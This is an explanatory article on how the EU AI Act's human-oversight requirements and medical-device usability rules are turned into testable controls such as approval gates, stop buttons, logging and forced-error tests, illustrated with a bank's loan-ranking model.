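# How human-oversight requirements in AI regulation become technical controls

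## What oversight rules ask for and what a control is

Human oversight of an automated system means assigning a person to watch the system and to stop or correct it when needed. Laws on medical devices, medicines, finance and artificial intelligence all require some form of it, but they usually state the aim and leave the means open. For example, the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". An engineer cannot work out from that sentence alone what to build or how to check that it works.

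Suppose a bank uses a model to rank loan applications. The software company that trained the model and sells it is the provider, the organisation that builds a system or puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The model scores each application, the highest scores go to the top of the list, and a loan officer is responsible for overseeing the result. The officer's oversight does not take the model out of the high-risk category. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system is high-risk if it materially influences a decision such as an assessment of creditworthiness, even if a manager signs off at the end.

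### From the law to the evidence

Several documents with different authors lie between the sentence in the law and the loan officer's screen.

| Link | Who writes it | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The European Parliament and the Council | People must be able to oversee the ranking model effectively |
| Guidance | The Commission and national regulators | Advice that an officer should validate each proposed decision |
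| Technical standard | Expert committees at standards bodies | A procedure for choosing, building and testing oversight measures |
| Control | The provider and the deployer | A screen that holds each loan offer until an officer approves it |
| Evidence | The provider and the deployer, from logs and tests | The share of wrongly ranked applications that officers caught |

Guidance explains the law but is not legally binding. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and suggests measures for each. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 dealt only with which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves was still to follow.

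Standards carry more legal weight. The Commission requests them, and a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts them with experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden to public authorities to show that the product breaks the law. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use it must prove compliance without that presumption.

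The oversight standard has not reached that point. The German standards body DIN lists it as a draft, open for public comment until 7 October 2026, in its catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the drafting process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

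A control is a function or procedure that someone can test, such as an approval gate, an order limit or a stop button. Saying that a loan officer exercises judgement is too vague to count as one. A rule that no offer leaves the bank until an officer has opened the applicant's file and recorded a decision is a control, because a tester can try to send an offer without opening the file and see whether the software blocks it. Article 14 lets the provider build such measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company can program the gate, but only the bank can give its officers enough time per file and the authority to say no.

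The tester's attempt shows that the gate closes, but not whether the officer at the gate would notice a bad ranking. Much of the existing compliance material does not cover that second question. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act into a list of checks and labels each one either a "control", which in the paper means a check on procedures, safeguards and documents, or a test of how the system behaves. Five of the seven checks on technical robustness are tests, but none of the seven checks on human oversight is. The paper does not present the list as exhaustive, so the lack of oversight tests does not prove that oversight cannot be tested.

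AESIA proposes a way to do it. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that produces deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it outside live operation to check whether its staff spot the errors. In one of the guide's examples, a system for granting public aid proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income, and the official has to catch it. The same mode would suit the loan model. However, the guide's list of 32 documents that could go into a compliance file includes a manual describing the forced-error function but has no entry for the results.

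Logs can fall short in a similar way. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the Act's recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. An entry reading "approved, 14:02, officer 7" shows that somebody clicked, but not what was on the officer's screen or whether it was enough to judge the case.

### A necessary step or a power to intervene

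Engineers and lawyers describe the officer's position as human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop, but they use both terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "in the loop" can mean a worker who labels training examples or a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If outputs take effect by default but the person can prevent or change them, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

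If the bank's software holds every offer until an officer clicks "approve", nothing goes out while the officer is at lunch. If it instead sends each offer after thirty minutes unless an officer objects, offers go out even while the officer is away. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between these two designs, although they are adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on a widely used ten-step scale of automation.

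Whether a person serves as a gate or a switch depends on the decision. If a bank requires an officer to sign every approval but sends rejections automatically, the officer is a gate for approvals and at best a switch for rejections, even though rejected applicants have the most reason to want a person involved.

An officer who reviews the day's decisions before the letters go out can still stop any of them, but a review after that can only change how the system treats later applicants. Baum and Laux also count a third arrangement as on-the-loop, in which people set limits in advance, such as no automatic offer above €20,000, and revise them as results come in. This may be the only workable form of oversight for software agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this arrangement is compatible with Article 14, but raises the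 problem of who would be responsible for it, since Article 14 places its duties on providers.

AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk uses. It advises against human-on-the-loop, by which it means reversing an action afterwards, because some harm is hard to undo. Baum and Laux come close to the opposite view. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop, but provides no oversight if they don't judge any of the cases. A well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present.

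The disagreement is partly about definitions, since AESIA's leaves out the thirty-minute veto. It is also substantive, and each side is partly right. A gate is safer where a mistake is irreversible, as with the insulin pump that AESIA uses as its other example, because a doctor can correct a dose only before it is injected. But a gate ensures only that somebody acted, not that they looked at the output first, and people have a well-known tendency, called automation bias, to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

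### One decision, a running system, a model

Even an attentive officer at a well-designed gate will miss some faults. If the model ranks applicants from one district slightly too low, each file will look plausible, and the pattern will appear only when someone compares a few thousand of them. So it matters exactly what a person is assigned to oversee.

Overseeing one decision means checking an applicant's ranking. The control is an override, which lets the officer replace the system's output with a different decision if it is wrong. Overseeing the running system means watching totals and trends, such as approval rates by week or district. The controls are an alarm when these drift and a way to halt the ranking. A halt needs a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. For the bank, that could mean sending applications to staff for manual handling so that they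 don't go unanswered. Overseeing the model means asking whether the bank should use it at all, including what data the company trained it on, where it fails, and whether it needs retraining or a narrower use. The people who can answer that rarely work at the loan desk, and their control is the power to refuse or withdraw the model.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. The "real-time" layer corrects single outputs before they do harm. The "systemic" layer monitors aggregate behaviour and can recalibrate, retrain or redesign, so it covers both the running system and the model. The "compliance" layer enforces legal and contractual duties. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a safety officer watches for drift across many, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups.

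Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues used their documentation template to examine a hiring system and found two formally appointed overseers, with a risk that each would leave problems to the other.

### Why legislators write principles

The open wording is deliberate, and it recurs across fields to varying degrees. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible. EU medicines law is more specific about the person, requiring a named expert, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch before it goes on sale, whatever software helped to make or test it. MiFID II, the EU's securities markets law, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "effective systems and risk controls". The AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, in proportion to the risk.

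AI, medical devices, toys and machinery all fall under the same European framework for product law (CEN and CENELEC training deck, 2026). The framework dates from 1985. According to CEN's *The 'New Approach'*, the law sets the results a product must achieve, and suppliers choose the technical means, with voluntary standards to help them. In medicines and finance, regulators write much more of the technical detail themselves.

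One reason for this style is that the same article has to cover uses as varied as the loan model, the insulin pump and a system that marks exams. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that overseeing a self-driving car may take hours of sustained vigilance, while overseeing credit scores may call for training in moral reasoning, so no single specification fits both. Legislators can be exact where the use is narrow, and they were in one case, remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

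Technology also changes faster than statutes. A rule that prescribed a particular screen layout or type of explanation would become outdated, and even the standards meant to keep up take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Oversight needs to be proportionate, too. Having two officers review every file might be sensible for large mortgages but excessive for a €200 overdraft, so Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

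However, CEN insists that requirements of this kind must contain enough information for someone to assess whether a product meets them. Bitkom's *Conformity assessment without current or listed harmonised European standards* (2025) cites a 2008 EU decision to the same effect, and adds that the assessment must be possible even where no standard exists. That is a reasonable demand for a pressure vessel, because an engineer can calculate the load at which the steel gives way, but there is no agreed figure for "effectively overseen". Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

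Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and that an organisation under audit can always explain afterwards why its set-up was the best possible. Checklists don't solve this if they only turn the law into questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for hiring tools that includes whether overseers are "adequately trained", but "adequately" is as open to interpretation as "effectively". The bank could produce a training certificate, a stop button and a line in the officer's job description, and answer yes to every question, even if its officers approve whatever the model ranks first.

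The uncertainty also harms honest firms. Langer and colleagues expect it to affect small businesses without a compliance department most, and some of these may hold back from using AI at all. Instead of a checklist, they propose testing overseers by having them work with the system for a set time and counting how often they detect bad outputs and correct them properly. Such studies are expensive, they need staff who know how to run experiments, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to the next. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, nonetheless expects the standards to move in that direction. Its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, accepts that no standard can list the right oversight measures for every system, but calls for clear requirements on how providers select, implement and test them, with people taking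 part in the tests where necessary.

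## How European standards turn the AI Act's oversight article into functions

Most phrases in Article 14's five paragraphs match something an engineer can build or a manager can arrange. Article 26 covers what the deployer must do once the system is in use. Neither article prescribes a design, so the functions below are examples of what the bank and its software company could choose.

| Provision | Phrase in the Act | Function it can become in the loan software |
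|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | "human-machine interface tools" | A review screen for each application and a dashboard for the totals |
| 14(2) | "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | A list of things that could go wrong, with a measure and a responsible person for each |
| 14(3) | "commensurate with the risks" | A rule that sends larger loans to a more senior officer |
| 14(4)(a) | "detecting and addressing anomalies" | An alarm when approval rates drift |
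| 14(4)(b) | "automation bias" | Practice sessions with deliberately wrong rankings |
| 14(4)(c) | "correctly interpret" | The main reasons for a score, next to the score |
| 14(4)(d) | "not to use" | A route for handling an application without the model |
| 14(4)(d) | "disregard, override or reverse" | Ways to set a score aside, replace an outcome or undo a decision |
| 14(4)(e) | "'stop' button" | A halt that passes waiting applications to staff |
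| 14(5) | "at least two natural persons" | For biometric identification only: a lock that opens after two separate confirmations |
| 26(2) | "competence, training and authority" | Login rights that depend on passing an assessment and include the right to say no |

In *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish supervisor AESIA describes what the interface should show an official who grants public aid: how accurate the system has been, whether it treats similar families alike, and every prediction and decision it has made. Technicians should see the same information in technical terms. Applicants should get an explanation in plain language, including what would have to change for the aid to be granted. If the loan officer's dashboard compared similar applicants in this way, it could reveal that the model ranks one district too low.

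Paragraph 4 obliges the provider to enable overseers to do certain things, but not to make sure that they do them. Point (b) is the hardest to turn into a function because it concerns a state of mind, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could meet that wording with a warning banner, which they might soon stop noticing. AESIA's forced-error mode, which deliberately plants errors, takes more work from everyone involved. The guide excludes it from live operation, where a planted error could turn into a real one, and calls for test cases like those the staff will meet in practice. The deployer should use it before launch and again in training.

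Point (d) lists four similar powers. An officer who decides not to use the system handles the application without running the model, perhaps because the applicant's income comes from abroad and the model's training data included few such cases. Disregarding an output means leaving the score in the file and deciding on other grounds, and overriding it means entering a different result in its place. Reversing means undoing something that has already taken effect. This is probably the most expensive of the four to build because it requires changes outside the model. If the bank has already rejected someone, staff have to reopen the application, write to the applicant and correct every other system that received the rejection. The Act doesn't define these terms, so other readings are possible.

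For point (e), AESIA recommends a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, whether people approve each output or only monitor the system. It also recommends a business continuity plan so work can continue without the system.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5, the most specific part of the article, covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a database of faces. It requires two people to confirm a match "separately", which software could enforce by keeping the match locked until two different accounts have confirmed it. Although the law doesn't mention it, it would also make sense to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, because the confirmations are hardly separate if the second reviewer can simply agree with the first.

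The exception to the two-person rule applies only in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't use the exception without such a law, and the rest of Article 14 still applies to it.

AESIA's guide is confusing about who falls under the rule. It describes identification as a search through a whole population, and contrasts it with "recognition" against a limited, preselected group, as when a phone unlocks. The Act instead defines identification as comparison with people stored in a database, with no minimum size, and its high-risk list leaves out systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Comparing people against a watchlist of 200 would therefore count as identification, though a reader of the guide might conclude otherwise.

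### The people at the deployer

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the deployer must also follow the instructions for use, put the oversight measures into practice, make sure that the input data suit the purpose, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. The Act treats a bank's duty to monitor the system as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal-governance rules of financial services law.

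Training is the easiest of these to turn into a control. AESIA recommends a final assessment, and special attention whenever the provider changes the model or the data. The bank could block an officer's account until the officer passes the assessment.

Authority can also be visible in the software. If an officer needs a manager's signature to overrule the model but not to follow it, the officer has less authority than the job description suggests. Support largely means giving officers enough time, which the bank could protect by capping the number of files each officer handles per day.

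### From the request to the Official Journal

In June 2025 the European Commission replaced its 2023 request for AI standards, which predated the Act, with one that fits the adopted text. The new request covers Article 14 and other requirements for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months. After the Commission cites a finished standard in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

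The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system itself, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. So the software company could rely on the oversight standard, but the bank would still have to show by other means that its officers are competent and have real authority.

The Commission's review of drafts also favours requirements that can be tested on the product. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission describes the checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. That last criterion fits human oversight poorly, because oversight depends heavily on a company's competence and resources. In February 2025, about a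 dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fit together.

The oversight text has moved twice. CEN and CENELEC first planned a single draft, prEN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight, and the catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards institute, still has an entry describing it that way. In March 2026 ISS registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, but the Part 3 that DIN published on 7 August 2026 covered only human oversight. Older guidance from AESIA and VDE can therefore mislead, because it directs readers to Part 1, which now covers only logging.

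The enquiry on Part 3 closed on 7 October 2026, and the text is still a draft. A year earlier, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced exceptional measures to finish the key AI standards by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete the six most delayed drafts. The oversight standard will probably miss that date. The enquiry on a related quality management standard closed in early 2026, and that standard had reached its formal vote by mid-year, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. At that pace, the oversight standard would reach its formal vote in spring 2027.

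The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, is also late. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public saw it. The enquiry began in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

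A standard that appeared in mid-2027 would leave the loan-software company a few months to apply it. If the standards fall short, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It could also issue guidance to use until the standards are ready.

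### What the oversight draft contains

DIN sells the draft from €105.20, but the table of contents is free to read. Its headings outline a procedure in which the provider first identifies risk scenarios, then sets a reaction timeframe, and then selects and documents oversight measures.

The reaction timeframe may be the most useful idea in the list, because it turns part of "effective" into a testable number. Suppose the loan software also freezes accounts when it detects possible fraud. A customer whose account is frozen by mistake may miss a rent payment within two days. If the responsible officer reads the alerts only on Fridays, the oversight fails, however good their judgement is. For an insulin pump, the timeframe may be minutes.

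Three further headings deal with cases where that arithmetic doesn't work out. The first covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as systems that act faster than a person can respond. The second covers "overload and conflict". An officer who receives 300 alerts in a day would count as overloaded. Conflict could mean two overseers who give opposite instructions, or possibly an overseer whose bonus depends on approving loans. The third is a review of who has which oversight task, which could reveal that an overseer has left or taken on too much.

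The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. At the bank, a retrospective review could be a weekly check of a sample of decisions. An alert-triggered intervention would begin when the software flags a case, such as an applicant unlike any in the training data. Continuous monitoring would mean someone watches the approval rates while the system runs.

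None of the three is obviously the gate that AESIA recommends for most high-risk systems. Whether one of them covers it depends largely on what "retrospective" means. If it means after the model has produced its ranking but before the bank sends the letter, the gate belongs in that category. If it means after the decision has taken effect, the draft gives the most space to arrangements that AESIA advises against, at least outside biometric identification. In that case, AESIA, a supervisor, would disagree significantly with the standard that providers are likely to follow, and the standard would be closer to the position of Baum and Laux.

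A separate part of the draft covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. It includes conditions for doing this and "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after the provider's own precautions. Without such limits, a company whose model often misjudges self-employed applicants could leave the model as it is and use the manual to tell the bank to be careful with those applicants.

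Two clauses cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Together they take up less than a page, while the three categories of measures take up about four. Clauses that short can require a test, but they have little room to specify how many reviewers should take part or how many errors they must catch. Providers may therefore be largely free to choose between checklists and tests with real overseers.

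The functions for intervening follow the Act closely. Disregard, override, reverse and safe-state transition each have a clause. The decision not to use the system at all has no clause of its own, perhaps because the officer can leave the software closed without any function in the product. But if the bank's process accepts only applications with a score attached, somebody has to build a way to submit them without one.

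The draft is more detailed on biometric identification. Its headings include technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other, and competency requirements for reviewers. The competency requirements are in tension with the Commission's criterion that standards should regulate products, not the competence of companies. But the draft could hardly omit them, because the Act itself requires competent reviewers for these systems.

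### Logging the system and the person

Without system records, there is no evidence that oversight took place. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The draft standard for logging, prEN 18229-1 of May 2026, groups events by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, detecting possible substantial modifications to the system, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. Providers must also keep reassessing which events to log.

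The European draft takes much of its technical content from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard places this technical specification in the legal framework and adds an annex that matches its clauses to the Act. The presumption of conformity depends on that annex. Neither standard was final in June 2026, when the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had just entered its enquiry.

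The logging requirements are again most specific for biometric systems, whose logs must cover the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who took part in the review. For other high-risk systems, no heading in the draft mentions the reviewer, although the general categories could include a reviewer's actions.

AESIA's guide is clearer on this point. It recommends that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did, whether that person approves each output or only watches. With both in the log, the bank can count how often officers depart from the model, but it can't tell whether they did so in the right cases. If officers changed 3% of rankings, they may have caught every error or missed nearly all of them, depending on how many rankings were wrong.

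An international draft standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It may help a company design its procedures, but as its title indicates, it offers guidance, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14. Even an international standard with firm requirements may not suit the Act. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a basis for the Act's quality-management duty and rejected it, partly because "risk" has a different meaning in the Act. ISO management standards largely address risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

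### Who decides what is good enough

Some of these technical choices are also choices about rights. The clause on infeasible intervention helps determine when a system may run even though nobody can intervene in time. The definition of retrospective review may determine whether a person reviews a loan application before it is rejected or only afterwards. Experts on a standards committee make these choices, and the public can't find out who most of them work for.

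Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took this complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It based its argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group concluded that the drafting of standards should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting.

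The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to drafts or minutes. It said releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it didn't have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under a code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identities or employers without consent.

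In response to the charge that industry dominates the standards work, the Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It added that technical standards need industry expertise and that the EU funds other groups to take part. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000 a year for all their standards work.

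The survey doesn't settle much because it counts people rather than the hours they put in or the text they write. The "independents" may also include consultants whose clients the campaign group wanted to identify. The Commission also acknowledges that civil society organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was a meaningful check on their substance. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

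The Commission has a reasonable legal case, but its answer is of limited use to the people the standard will affect. A rejected applicant can demand to read the standard once it has legal effect, but by then the experts have made their choices. The Commission's final review doesn't fully replace openness during drafting either. The Commission says it can't interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the law's requirements, and Article 14 is worded so loosely that several quite different standards would meet them. The public enquiry does give outsiders a say before the standard is final, but few seem to use it. The comment page of BSI, the British standards body, shows four comments on the oversight draft.

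*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer group BEUC, argues that laws should be substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion, and that these bodies should not define fundamental rights. It also calls for the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check that new proposals don't delegate lawmaking. This would help with future laws, but the AI Act has already delegated decisions about Article 14 to standards bodies.

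The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 regulation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology think tank OpenForum Europe on 7 October 2026, the day the enquiry on the oversight draft closed.

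## Medical devices: testing the user and the interface together

The draft European oversight standard gives little space to testing whether people notice a system's errors. Medical device regulators have more experience with this kind of testing. They treat many user mistakes as design faults that the manufacturer could have foreseen, and they expect manufacturers to watch people use a device before it goes on sale.

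The main American guide is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the US. It draws on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, and shares much of its approach with IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering. The FDA revised the guide on 3 August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision updated the guide's terms to match current versions of the standards and left the core expectations unchanged.

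### Finding the critical tasks

The manufacturer starts by listing what users do with the device and how each step could go wrong. FDA calls this a use-related risk analysis. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, set out the columns that FDA recommends for it. Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected growths on the video while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. One line of its analysis might contain these entries:

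| Column | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Inspect the whole image, including areas without a mark |
| Possible use error | The doctor looks only at the marked areas |
| Hazardous situation | A growth that the software missed stays in the bowel |
| Potential harm | Late diagnosis of cancer |
| Severity of harm | Serious |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | A second look at each section with the marks switched off |
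| Validation method | A simulated examination in which the software misses a growth |

A task is critical if a user who does it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. FDA tells manufacturers to judge this mainly by the severity of the potential harm, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and many errors are found only when someone watches people use the device. A manufacturer therefore can't drop a critical task from its analysis just because it believes most doctors are careful.

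Accepting a wrong output is less obviously a use error. Under the 2016 definition, a use error is something the user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user didn't expect, and could cause harm. Device failure must not be the sole cause. When the software misses a growth, the device has failed, but the doctor has also failed if the manufacturer expected them to inspect the whole image. Failures of oversight therefore fit the definition. However, a manufacturer could record the miss purely as an algorithm error, and then the usability test would never cover the doctor's part in it.

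### Safe design before warnings

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls by how well they work. The best option is a design that removes the hazard, such as a connector that fits only the correct port. Protective measures, such as interlocks, alarms and warning screens, come next. Information for safety, which includes manuals and training, comes last. According to FDA, it ranks last because users have to remember the information, the manual may not be at hand, and the effects of training fade.

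By this ranking, some common forms of human oversight are weak. An instruction in the manual for the doctor to verify every result is only information for safety. Software that prevents the doctor from closing the report until they have reviewed each section of the bowel is a protective measure, although it can't ensure that the doctor paid attention.

FDA's guide suggests automating functions that people often get wrong by hand, as an example of safe design, the highest-ranked kind of risk control. This example is harder to apply to oversight. Software that calculates an insulin dose prevents arithmetic slips, but it also gives the nurse the new task of noticing when the calculated dose is wrong. FDA tells manufacturers to check that a risk control hasn't introduced new hazards, so the new task should get its own line in the analysis. If the company skips that step, it could end up with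 an oversight task that nobody has tested.

### Formative and summative tests

IEC 62366-1 distinguishes formative evaluation, which takes place during development, from summative evaluation of the finished interface. The FDA calls summative evaluation "human factors validation testing."

Formative tests can be informal. A company might give a rough prototype to a few nurses and ask them to think aloud as they use it. Its own employees can take part. The aim is to find weaknesses while they are still easy to fix.

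The summative test has stricter rules. Participants must represent the real users, so employees are normally excluded. They work with the final design and the final instructions, under realistic conditions, and perform every critical task. The company defines success for each task beforehand. Participants may not think aloud, because people don't normally do that at work. If real users would receive training, participants get similar training, then a break of at least an hour or so to let them forget some of it. Observers record errors and near misses, ask questions to check knowledge they can't observe, and interview each participant at the end.

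In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line that is still attached to the patient. Two others make no mistake but say the same screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error again. In another example, a user ignores a warning that the device is overheating because it has given false alarms before. FDA lists reducing the false alarms as the first remedy, ahead of changes to the manual or training.

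A manufacturer that finds a serious use error has to show that its remedy works, or that nothing practical would reduce the error further and the device's benefits outweigh the risk. Promising more training or a fix in the next version isn't enough. FDA accepts the second argument for people who have read the warning but still skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, because "that's just not how I do it". A manufacturer might make the same argument about doctors who know they should look beyond the software's marks but don't. That argument would be weaker, because the way the software presents its marks may be part of why they stop looking.

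### What 15 users can show

The 2016 guide recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A device for both nurses and patients would need 30.

Suppose each of 15 users makes a certain error with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 avoid it is (1 − *p*)^15, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15.

| Share of users who make the error | Chance that a test with 15 users reveals it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
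|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 2% | 26% | 149 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 users will probably reveal an error that one user in ten makes, but about three times out of four it will miss an error that one in fifty makes. For a device with 100,000 users, that rarer error would affect 2,000 of them. Even a test with no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. If 18% of users were prone to a mistake, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 15 would make it.

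FDA supports the number 15 with a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people tested a piece of software. Samples of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. But the known problems were only those that at least one of the 60 people had found. A problem that affects one user in 200 has a 74% chance of affecting none of the 60, in which case it would be missing from the total. The experiment is good evidence that 15 people find most of what 60 people find, but it tells us little about rarer problems.

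FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative, a way to find which part of the interface causes trouble and why. The agency sets no acceptable error rate. It also notes that no formula can give the correct sample size for a particular device, because the probability of an error differs from user to user and is unknown beforehand.

The small sample is less of a problem for testing human oversight if the tester deliberately includes a software error. Suppose the bowel software misses a growth in one examination in 50, and doctors overlook half of the growths it misses. Software and doctor then miss the same growth in one examination in 100, so a tester watching 15 ordinary examinations would have only a 14% chance of seeing this happen. If the tester instead shows 15 doctors a recording in which the software misses a growth, at least one will almost certainly overlook it. The guide allows for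 this, since it asks manufacturers to consider rare scenarios that could cause serious harm.

Planting a mistake still wouldn't measure the catch rate precisely. If 12 of the 15 doctors found the growth, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 52% to 96%. Participants would also know someone was watching them, and a single session can't reproduce the state of mind of a doctor who has seen the software be right 2,000 times. Larger reader studies, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without AI, can measure such effects better.

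### When decision software is not a device

Some clinical software avoids these tests altogether because US law doesn't treat it as a medical device. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, which replaced a version from 6 January after a minor correction. The software has to meet four criteria:

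- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

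The bowel software fails the first criterion because it analyses images. A program that reads a patient's record and lists treatments for kidney failure could pass all four, depending on what it shows the doctor.

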